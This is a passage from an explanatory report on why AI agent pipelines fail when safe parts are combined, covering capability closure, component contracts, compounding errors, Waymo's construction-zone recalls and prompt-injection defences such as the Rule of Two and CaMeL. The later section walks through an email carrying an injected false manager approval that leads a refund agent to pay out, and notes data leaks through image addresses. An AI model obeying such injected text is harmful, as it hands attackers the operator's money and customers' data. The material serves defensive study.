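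{read customer records, send email to outsiders} → disclose customer records

A rule with two or more capabilities on the left is a conjunctive dependency. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything reachable from A. Computing it means starting with A and repeatedly adding what the rules enable, using only rules whose left-side capabilities are all in the set already, until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

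Spera's main theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe when combined. The proof needs only three capabilities, u, v and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule, {u, v} → f.

- cl({u}) = {u}, because the rule also needs v. So {u} is safe.
- cl({v}) = {v}, because the rule also needs u. So {v} is safe.
- cl({u, v}) = {u, v, f}, which contains f. So the combination is unsafe.

In the refund assistant, u is reading customer records, v is sending email to outsiders, and f is disclosing the records. The team that builds the search step can test it for months without a leak, because it sends nothing outside the shop. The mail tool can write to anyone, but on its own it has no private data to send. Once the shop connects the two, the assistant can email customer records to outsiders.

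The theorem depends on rules that require two or more capabilities together. If every rule had just one capability on its left side, anything reachable from A and B combined could be traced back to a single capability in A or in B, so cl(A ∪ B) would equal cl(A) ∪ cl(B). Combining two safe sets would then always give a safe set, and checking each component separately would be enough.

Checking them in pairs may not be enough either. Suppose the refund assistant accepts any order number that a customer types, and consider these two rules:

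{accept any order number, look up orders} → read a stranger's order

{read a stranger's order, email the claimant} → disclose a stranger's address

| Round | Capabilities added |
|---|---|
| Start | Accept any order number; look up orders; email the claimant |
| 1 | Read a stranger's order |
| 2 | Disclose a stranger's address |

The three starting capabilities are unsafe only when all three are combined. The shop can fix this by making the search step return an order only if the claim came from the email address on that customer's account. The assistant can then read only the claimant's own orders, so the second rule never applies.

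### How common such combinations are, and what it costs to check

To find out how often real tasks have this structure, Spera examined 900 records of software agents using several tools, taken from two public collections. He found conjunctive dependencies in 42.6% of them (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench, where a program inferred the dependencies, and 36.5% in TaskBench, whose creators had already labeled them. Two people checked a tenth of the ToolBench records by hand and agreed well (0.81, where 1 is perfect). Spera listed results from two more collections as pending.

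The 42.6% figure shows that capabilities often depend on each other in the way the theorem requires. It does not measure danger, because most conjunctive dependencies are harmless and useful. In Spera's example of a trip to Paris, an agent can book a flight only after it has both found the best price and checked the visa requirements. Spera acknowledges that the figure does not show that any accident occurred.

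Checking one complete system takes little computation. For each rule, a program counts how many of the required capabilities are still missing and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. With n capabilities and m rules that each require at most k capabilities, the work grows in proportion to n + mk. For 100 capabilities and 300 rules that each require up to three, that is about 1,000 steps.

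A company that regularly adds and removes agents from different suppliers might want to list every dangerous combination in advance, but this can be much harder. Spera suggests listing the minimal unsafe sets, which become safe if any one capability is removed. Suppose a harmful result needs 20 ingredients, and two different tools can supply each one. Every choice of one tool per ingredient is a minimal unsafe set, so there are 2²⁰ of them, or more than a million.

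Spera also states that deciding whether a particular set is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete, a label for problems with no known fast method. This appears to be a mistake, because one can compute the closure of the whole set, then the closure with each capability left out in turn. For a set of ten capabilities, that takes 11 quick calculations. The difficulty comes from the number of sets to check.

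Spera says that the mathematics is elementary. Logicians have long known that rules with several conditions behave like this, and security specialists have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless permissions into a harmful one. His contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents. He also has a commercial interest in it, because he works for Minerva CQ, which has a provisional patent application on the method.

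A better search step fixes the problem in the refund assistant, so he goes too far in concluding that better component design cannot fix it. The proof shows only that a system can be unsafe even when each component is safe alone. The designer of the search step needs some information about the rest of the system to see that the fix is necessary.

More seriously, the calculation can find only dangers that follow from the listed capabilities and rules. If nobody writes down that reading records and sending email together allow disclosure, the program will classify the assistant as safe. The list is especially hard to complete for language models. Someone listing the capabilities of a model from *Deep Ignorance* might reasonably leave out the hazardous knowledge its developers had removed, and forget that a search tool could supply it.

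The list of capabilities also has to be detailed enough. If it contained only "read records" and "send email", every refund assistant would count as unsafe, since even a proper reply contains details of the customer's order. A filter cannot be added to the list as another component, because adding a capability never shrinks the closure. The analyst has to delete the rule that the filter is supposed to block, which assumes that the filter always works. The method also handles the double refund poorly, because that failure results from missing information and the rules describe only what components have.

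### Contracts between components

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *Composing Safe Systems?* (Rushby, 2011) distinguishes properties that need to hold most of the time from those that must always hold. A laptop, for example, should work most of the time but must never catch fire. Engineers can predict the first kind of property fairly well from a system's parts. They are much less able to predict whether a property will always hold, because accidents usually come from interactions that nobody expected. For this reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only whole airplanes and engines, not their components.

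Some unexpected interactions use a connection the designers did not know about. Engineers prevent these by partitioning, which restricts which components can communicate or share memory. Other unexpected interactions happen over intended connections. For these, Rushby describes assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component has a contract stating what it needs from its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. If component A guarantees property p as long as property q holds, and component B guarantees q as long as p holds, then under certain technical conditions the two together guarantee both.

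This argument works if both promises hold at the start and each holds for one more step whenever the other has held so far. Neither promise can then be the first to fail, so the argument is sound even though it may look circular. If the promises were not known to hold at the start, the argument would prove nothing, much as two people who each agree to pay only after the other has paid may never exchange any money.

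Contracts for part of the refund assistant might look like this:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Order database | Staff enter every sale and delivery | The record shows every sale and delivery |
| Search step | The sender's email address is genuine | Every order it returns belongs to the sender |
| Decision model | The record shows every earlier refund | It never proposes a second refund |
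| Mail tool | The reply contains only the sender's information | The reply goes only to the sender's address |

The decision model needs a complete record of refunds, but nothing in the table provides one. Before paying any claims, the shop could have seen from this table that a double refund was possible.

Contracts work only if somebody thinks of the right assumptions. Two companies that build components for general use may know nothing about each other's products, and Rushby notes that it takes luck or unusual foresight for their contracts to fit. One remedy is to design a component first and then work out the weakest assumptions under which it meets its guarantee. The component will then meet that guarantee in any environment that satisfies those assumptions, including one that nobody has built yet.

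Rushby shows how software can help find weaknesses in a design, using a safety device in which two identical processors do the same calculation and a checker compares the answers. If the answers differ, the device shuts down. The obvious weakness is that both processors might fail and give the same wrong answer, but an automated search found several more. In one, both processors work perfectly, but the part that distributes the input sends a different wrong value to each, and the two values happen to produce the same result, so the checker accepts a wrong answer. Once someone knows about this weakness, it is easy to fix by having each processor pass along its input as well as its output, so that the checker can compare both.

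*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives several reasons why such contracts are hard to apply to language models. Suppliers can update a model without the system owner's control, so the model that the shop tested in March may not be the one it uses in April. A model's behavior also depends heavily on its instructions, the documents that a search returns and the tools it can use, and the contract's assumptions would have to cover all of these. Larger scale, further training or a new harness can also give a model abilities that are not in any specification, so engineers cannot trace everything it does back to something they asked for.

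Assume-guarantee reasoning in its usual form requires guarantees that always hold, so the property listed for the decision model in the table does not qualify. Even 10,000 test claims without a second refund would support only a low error rate under the test conditions.

The shop can often use ordinary software to enforce the promise. Rushby describes simple monitors that check a safety property and shut down the main component if it violates that property. Here the payment tool could keep its own list of refunded orders, import the old refunds from the accounting program, and reject a refund for any order already on the list. This would prevent double refunds whatever the decision model proposed, provided that staff made every later refund through the same tool. It works because a few lines of code can check whether an order is on the list. The shop still depends on the model's error rate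 for correct explanations of the refund policy, which such code can't check.

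## How errors and distribution shift pass from one stage to the next

Ordinary code can stop a second refund, but much of what the refund assistant does depends on models that are right only most of the time. The shop can measure the error rate of each stage. It also needs to know the error rate of the whole chain, and the obvious way to calculate that from the stage rates can be far off.

### The product rule

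If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, and a single error ruins the result, then a task with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). If a check after each step repairs four errors in five, each step fails only 0.2% of the time, and the task succeeds about 90% of the time (0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90). But if the check also spoils one correct output in 500, the success rate drops to about 82%.

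Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the rule around to find the longest task a model can finish with a given success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Under the product rule, which multiplies the accuracies of the steps, a model that is 99% accurate at each step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. A small improvement in an already accurate model therefore lets it handle much longer tasks, although people often cite the product rule as a reason to doubt that language models can handle them.

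Sinha and colleagues present the formula as an illustration and state its two assumptions, that every step has the same independent chance of success and that the model never corrects itself. Real pipelines usually violate both assumptions.

Different steps often fail on the same inputs. Suppose every step fails on the 1% of emails that are unreadable scans and succeeds on the rest. Each step is still 99% accurate, but all 50 steps succeed on 99% of the emails, instead of the 61% expected if the steps failed independently. This dependence is harmful when the shop relies on one component to catch another's mistakes. A check that fails on the same scans corrects none of the errors, and two filters that miss the same emails stop no more than one would.

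Other errors do no harm. If the reader model misspells the customer's name, the money still goes to the card she used for the order.

Agents also correct many of their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents that browsed the web or edited documents and spreadsheets. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. Of 1,403 errors, the agents corrected 725, or 52%, often within a few steps. One agent looking up flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed at the next step and reopened the airline's page three steps later. In 172 cases the agent never visibly noticed the error but resolved it by carrying on with the task. The share of corrected errors ranged from 33% to 66%, depending on the model and the tasks. An agent that makes an error in 1%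 of steps and repairs half of them would complete 50 steps with no uncorrected error about 78% of the time.

An agent can recover this way only from mistakes it can undo, such as typing the wrong text in an address bar. It cannot take back a payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that when software returns an agent to an earlier saved state, the agent may repeat completed actions, including payments. A feature meant to repair errors could therefore cause the double refund. The paper also cites an analysis of 1,794 runs by coding agents, in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later. In the refund assistant, a wrong order number from the reader model may come to light only when a customer complains, after the refund has been paid.

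### Shift that the pipeline creates

The product rule also treats each stage's accuracy as fixed, although accuracy depends on what the stage receives. Suppose the shop tested its decision model on correct claim records. In use, the reader model sometimes puts the order number in the amount field, and the decision model receives a claim for a $4,417 kettle. It has never received such a record, so its test score is a poor guide to what it will do. This distribution shift comes from inside the pipeline, since the customers and their emails have not changed.

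Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how badly errors can compound in imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's actions. For example, a model might learn to steer from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do near the edge. A small steering error moves the model toward the edge, where it is more likely to make another.

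In the worst case, the model never recovers. Let ε be its chance of an error at each step while it is still in situations the expert met, and let T be the number of steps. An error at the first step spoils all T steps, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore roughly

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of T. Ross and Bagnell's general limit is T²ε more mistakes than the expert makes, and for some tasks the number really does grow that fast. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected numbers of wrong steps are:

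| Steps in the task | Each error spoils one step | The model never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 18.8 |

A year after this result, at a 2011 conference, the same two researchers and a colleague presented a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe it, the method works like this:

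1. Record the expert doing the task, and train the model on the recordings.
2. Let the model do the task, and record every situation it gets into, including those that follow its own mistakes.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each situation.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the training data cover the situations that the model itself brings about. Its mistakes then add at most about uTε, plus a constant, to the total loss. Here ε is the error rate in those situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This limit grows in proportion to T as long as u stays small. When a car drifts to the edge of a lane, u is small because a good driver can steer back. If a wrong action can send the car over a cliff, where no expert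 can help, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. For the shop, u is small when the clerk can still correct a misread amount and large once a payment has gone out.

Ross and colleagues also describe an older method, forward training, that suits the refund assistant. It trains a separate model for each step, in order, on the situations that the earlier models produce. This is impractical for a task with hundreds of steps, but the shop has only a few stages. It could run the finished reader model on several thousand old emails and have the clerk mark the right decision for each record, including the faulty ones. Trained on these decisions, the decision model could learn that when a record lists a kettle at $4,417, the amount is probably a misplaced order number. The shop would have to repeat this training whenever it replaced the reader model.

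Agents built on language models have a version of the driver's problem. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) observes that an agent chooses each action based on its whole history, including its own earlier reasoning, so all of that history can drift away from the training data. In the paper's method, a stronger model takes over at a random point in a weaker model's run and finishes the task, and the weaker model then learns from the part the stronger model completed. This needs fewer resources than DAgger but lacks its guarantee, because the stronger model determines every situation after the switch.

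*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) returned to the original idea, letting the weaker and stronger models alternate turn by turn while the stronger one supplied the right answers. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way reached 27.3% on software engineering tasks, beating representative published agents twice its size. The score is low by the standards of current large models, but the comparison suggests that training a model on its own mistakes still helps.

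### Improvements that make the whole worse

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one model does not always help the next. They call an improvement self-defeating if it makes a model better at its own task but makes a model further down the chain worse, even after engineers retrain the later model on the new inputs.

Wu and colleagues' main example is a system that could be used in a self-driving car. One model compares the images from two cameras and estimates how far each point shifts between them. Nearby objects shift more, so the system can calculate distances from these estimates, and other models use the distances to find cars and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues trained the first model in two ways, and the second reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. Yet the car detector's score, where higher is better, fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The improved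 model was more accurate for nearby points but less accurate for distant ones, and most of the cars were relatively far away.

The results for pedestrians had a different explanation. One detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the test counted only pedestrians within 20 meters, where the new distances were better. Its training data also included distant pedestrians, whose outlines had probably become noisier and harder to learn from. When the researchers trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the improved distances raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20.

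More accurate distances should usually help, and the same car detector scored 68.06 with perfect distances. However, a single average did not show where the errors had moved.

The same thing could happen in the refund assistant. Suppose the reader model records why each customer wants a refund, and the shop pays for items that arrived broken but not for items the customer broke. When an email is unclear, the old reader model usually leaves the reason blank, and the clerk spends $2 worth of time on it. A new reader model nearly always fills in a reason. Suppose also that every wrong reason leads to a wrong refund of $64:

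| Per 10,000 claims | Old reader model | New reader model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 9,000 | 9,700 |
| Reason left blank | 950 | 20 |
| Wrong reason | 50 | 280 |
| Cost of the clerk's time | $1,900 | $40 |
| Cost of wrong refunds | $3,200 | $17,920 |
| Total cost | $5,100 | $17,960 |

The new model is 97% accurate, up from 90%, but its errors cost the shop three and a half times as much as the old model's. Retraining the decision model would hardly help, because it receives the claim record and not the email, and a wrong reason in the record looks just like a right one. A better test of the reader model would count a wrong reason, which costs $64, as 32 times as bad as a blank, which costs $2. With that test, the shop would have kept the old model or trained the new one to leave more blanks.

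Errors can also cancel out. Suppose the old reader model always adds the $6 shipping fee to the amount, and the decision model has learned to subtract it. If the shop corrects the reader model, every customer will get $6 too little until someone retrains the decision model. Wu and colleagues also construct harder cases, in which two upstream models make opposite mistakes and a third model infers the right answer from the pattern. If one upstream model stops making mistakes, the pattern disappears, and retraining cannot restore it.

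### How language models react to earlier errors

To measure how errors build up, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word and has to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake.

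Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, possibly because long inputs confused the models or because the models imitated their own mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower when the record contained more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free record, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy, but past errors still reduced it.

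The Qwen3 "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each turn afresh. Showing the other models only their most recent turns helped. Asking them to check their own totals gave mixed results, partly because they also made errors when checking.

The best thinking models of 2025 also managed long chains within a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. By the product rule, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. Adding numbers is much simpler than handling a refund claim, and the test's scoring gives no credit for mistakes that a model later corrects. Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs on three more realistic tests and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled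 the same effect, though they acknowledge that such judgments are subjective.

Duan and colleagues found, however, that agents that had recovered from one error were better at recovering from later errors of the same type. A history of mistakes may therefore do harm if they were left uncorrected but some good if it includes the correction, though neither study tested this directly. The shop can avoid most of the problem by starting each claim with an empty history, which is harder for an agent that spends hours on one task.

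### Do several agents contain errors or spread them?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of agent team on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and programming. They tested 260 combinations of model, team and task set, all with the same tools and the same total amount of computing. Independent agents, whose answers the software joined together, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents under a coordinator.

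That does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. The figure estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce. The success rates give a much milder picture:

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to one agent | Estimated error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
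| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent agents failed only about a fifth more often. Kim and colleagues also found that the amplification figure did not significantly predict performance once they accounted for other features of a team, such as its efficiency.

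The task affected performance more than how the agents were organized. On financial analysis, where agents can study news, company filings and operations separately, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. One agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object, while a team with a coordinator assigned the recipe and the inventory to two unnecessary extra agents and used up computing on messages.

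Checks between agents caught some errors. With a coordinator, agents left out information established earlier in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for a single agent. But extra connections also led to misunderstandings and conflicts between agents, which occurred in 1.8% of cases with a coordinator and 12.4% when the agents could also contact each other directly.

Two newer papers trace specific errors through multi-agent systems. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the instructions of the first agent in a chain and found that the share of agents repeating it rose step by step. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked whether engineers could predict how errors spread by testing the agents separately. The researchers gave each agent a normal input and a version of it with an error, and measured how much the agent's output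 changed. They then combined these measurements along the connections between agents.

In its simplest form, this method multiplies the stages' responses to error instead of their success rates. If the reader model passes on half of an error and the decision model enlarges what it receives 1.6 times, 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 of the original error reaches the reply. The full method tracks four kinds of error separately, including false facts and invented details. Across six team designs and three Qwen models, its predictions of how strongly errors would spread had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical prediction. Using the method to choose which agent should receive extra documents raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over providing no documents, while using 16% more text.

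These results come from question-answering tasks, and another language model scored the errors. They still suggest a practical way for the shop to test a stage, by putting known mistakes into its input and measuring how many reach its output.

Using more capable models may not solve the problem. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models in a group reached almost complete agreement and corrected very few earlier errors, while small models stayed more independent. The paper attributes this to capable models giving more persuasive reasons, including for wrong answers, which makes the others more likely to defer. This seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that larger models carry out long tasks more reliably. Both could be true if larger models make fewer errors of their own but accept more of each other's.

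### Waymo's construction-zone failures

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes a failure in its driverless taxis that involved more than one stage of driving. On April 11 and 19, 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and, in June, decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

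The filing gives two causes: cars failed to recognize the construction zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. If recognition fails, the stage that chooses the car's actions receives a description of an open road, and continuing at freeway speed is a sensible response. If recognition works but the priorities are wrong, the car may still steer between the cones to avoid something else. Suppose a car recognizes 95% of construction zones and gives the right priority to 90% of those it recognizes. It would stay out of about 86% of all zones, and perfect recognition would raise that only to 90%. The filing links the April events to recognition but joins the two causes with "and/or" for those in May, so it doesn't show which repair mattered more.

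The events were also far from independent, with five on one day and seven on another. Cars that run the same software can repeat the same mistake, so a low error rate per trip does little to predict how many cars will make an error at one badly marked closure.

The June remedy addressed both causes. New software recognized construction zones better and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also slowed cars down when they detected they might already be in one, and Waymo made it easier for remote staff to help. Slowing down and remote help do not prevent the first mistake, but they reduce the harm it can lead to, which is the quantity u in the analysis of DAgger. Waymo began the update on June 16, resumed some freeway driving on June 25, and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

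After the problem recurred, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11 (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Three cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were trying to block Interstate 280. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the Burlingame incident had happened despite the earlier corrections. Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but it also paused freeway driving in its other markets. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

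About a week after the ban, Waymo announced two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for places where people direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that the recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, the entire driverless fleet. One of the recalls still had no fix at the end of November. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

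Waymo's overall record is better than these events might suggest. In the company's own published comparisons, its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. These comparisons are a better guide to a passenger's risk on an ordinary trip than a list of incidents, but a poor guide to the risk for a road crew, because a car that drives into a construction zone at speed and hits nobody does not count as an injury crash.

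## How text from outside gains control of tools

The refund assistant's errors so far have been accidents, but a sender can also cause one deliberately by hiding an instruction for the assistant in an email, which is called prompt injection. This works because a language model receives all its input as a single sequence of text. The harness joins the shop's instructions, the refund policy and the customer's email, and nothing in the combined text reliably marks which words have authority over the model. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the readiness to follow any instruction also makes these models useful.

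Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and a carelessly written program runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. A language model has no such separate channel, so the stronger defenses build one around it. Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In the injections that matter most for deployed systems, the attacker is whoever wrote the email, web page or document that the model reads, and the user is the victim.

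*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) showed early on that attackers can plant instructions in content that an application later retrieves. In one test, a short text in the middle of a Wikipedia article led a search application built on GPT-4 to look up a second page, which held further instructions.

### A sentence on its way to the payment tool

Suppose the email about the cracked kettle ends with a line, addressed to the shop's software, that falsely claims a manager has already approved the refund.

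| Stage | What happens to the sentence | What the sender gains |
|---|---|---|
| Reader model | Copies it into the "reason" field of the claim record | The wording of one field, as any customer would |
| Search step | Uses the reason as part of its query, and may return passages about managers' approvals | Some influence on what the decision model receives |
| Decision model | Accepts the approval as real and proposes to pay without applying the policy | The choice of action |
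| Filter model | Finds no abuse and no sum above the purchase price | Nothing further |
| Permission rule | Passes the payment on, because $64 is under $200 | Nothing further |
| Tools | Pay $64 from the shop's account | The money |

The sender gains the shop's authority at the decision model. Until then, the sentence is a statement that any customer is free to make. The decision model turns it into an approval, which only the shop can give. The sentence's origin is harder to recognize here than it was in the email, because the sentence now sits in a claim record that the shop's own software wrote. The payment tool confirms that the command comes from the assistant and pays with the shop's authority.

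An ordinary lie works differently. A human clerk may also believe a customer who falsely claims that a kettle arrived cracked, but the clerk knows that customers cannot approve their own refunds.

Real products have had the same weakness. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711), let attackers extract data without any action by the user (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, one by poisoning an agent's memory. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traced all four to one shared flaw.

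### Removing one of three ingredients

Willison argues that an agent can leak data to an attacker when it has three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The theft requires all three, so removing any one prevents it. A single tool can supply all three. For example, a tool for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, could read public comments written by anyone, open private projects, and publish changes.

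Companies usually fix such flaws by blocking the route through which the data leaves, but there are many such routes. Even loading an image can leak data, because the image's web address can contain the stolen text. People who connect tools from several suppliers have to watch for the combination themselves, since no single supplier controls it.

The refund assistant has all three ingredients. Restricting the mail tool to reply only to the address a claim came from would not remove the third, because in this attack the claimant is the attacker and would receive the stolen data. The earlier fix, which limits the search step to the sender's own orders, works better because it removes the private data. It would not prevent the false approval, however, because that attack steals no data.

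Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by broadening the conditions. Until there is a reliable way to detect prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

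Meta's example is an assistant that manages a person's inbox. Its designers could let it open mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to private data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent that needs to read untrusted text, use private data and write to untrusted recipients requires a person's approval or another reliable check.

Under this rule, the refund assistant needs more supervision than it has. It reads strangers' emails, opens customer records and pays out money, while the clerk reviews only large claims and those the filter blocks. Sending every claim to the clerk would satisfy the rule but defeat much of the assistant's purpose.

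The rule is easy to apply. Its main weakness is that it covers only what happens "in one session", and text can outlast a session. If the reader model saves the false approval in the customer's file, a later session that opens the file is processing untrustworthy input, even if it never opens an email. Meta acknowledges other limits: people may approve a warning without reading it, and the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes.

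### Deciding on the actions before reading the email

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow the principle to different degrees:

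| Design | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | If it is in the request itself, cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it receives any outside text | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
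| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads outside text and stores its answers under names such as VAR | Change the stored answers |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, which calls the tools and the reading models | Change the values that the program handles |
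| Context minimization | Software deletes the user's request from the model's input once the request has served its purpose | Influence the first step but not the final reply |

One example is an agent that collects the month's invoices and emails them to the accountants. With the map-reduce design, the most an attacker can do with a malicious file is have it counted as an invoice. Sending a fake invoice would achieve the same thing, so the attacker gains nothing from the injection.

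The shop could apply this idea with little effort by limiting the "reason" field to "arrived broken", "wrong item", "never arrived" and "other", and having ordinary code reject anything else. No field could then contain the false approval. A sender could still get "arrived broken" recorded, but a customer can already do that by writing that the kettle arrived broken. However, the clerk would have to deal with every claim marked "other".

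These designs limit what an agent can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a general-purpose agent, which may use any tool in response to anything it reads, is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current kinds of language models. They recommend building agents for narrower tasks.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is a more general design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It combines the dual-model design, which Willison had proposed in 2023, with an older security technique of labeling data by origin. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its operation, which comes down to five steps:

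1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Only the interpreter can call tools.
3. When the plan needs a fact from an untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and returns the fact in a set format, such as an email address.
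4. The interpreter stores the answer and labels it with where it came from and who may read it. The planning model never receives the answer itself.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the owner's rules to the tool, the values going into it and their labels. Each rule allows or denies the call.

In the refund assistant, the trusted request would come from the shop, and the customer's email would count as outside text. The plan might look like this:

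```
claim = quarantined_model(email, "order number and reason")
order = find_order(claim.order_number, sender)
if claim.reason == "arrived broken":
    pay(order.card, order.price)
    send_email(sender, "We have refunded your order.")
else:
    send_to_clerk(claim)
```

The planning model writes this program without seeing any text from the email, so the false approval cannot add a line to it. The amount comes from the order rather than from the customer. Only the quarantined model reads the injected sentence, which can at most change the order number or the reason.

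The last two steps are needed because separating the two models is not enough. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a plan that looks up Bob's email address in a discussion channel and emails him the time of a meeting. Someone could post a message in the channel that makes the quarantined model return the wrong address. The plan would run as written, but the email would go to a stranger. The interpreter has labeled the address as coming from an untrusted channel, so a rule can stop the email.

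If the shop refused any payment whose amount depends on untrusted text, it would block every refund. The interpreter finds the order using an order number from the email, and a value inherits the labels of everything it depends on, so the order's price carries the email's label. The shop needs a narrower rule, for example that the order must belong to the sender and the refund must equal the order's price.

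### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on teams of agents in which a coordinator hands out subtasks. They adapted AgentDojo, a collection of 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals in office work, banking, messaging and travel, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. They also tested their own extension, multi-CaMeL. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

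| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
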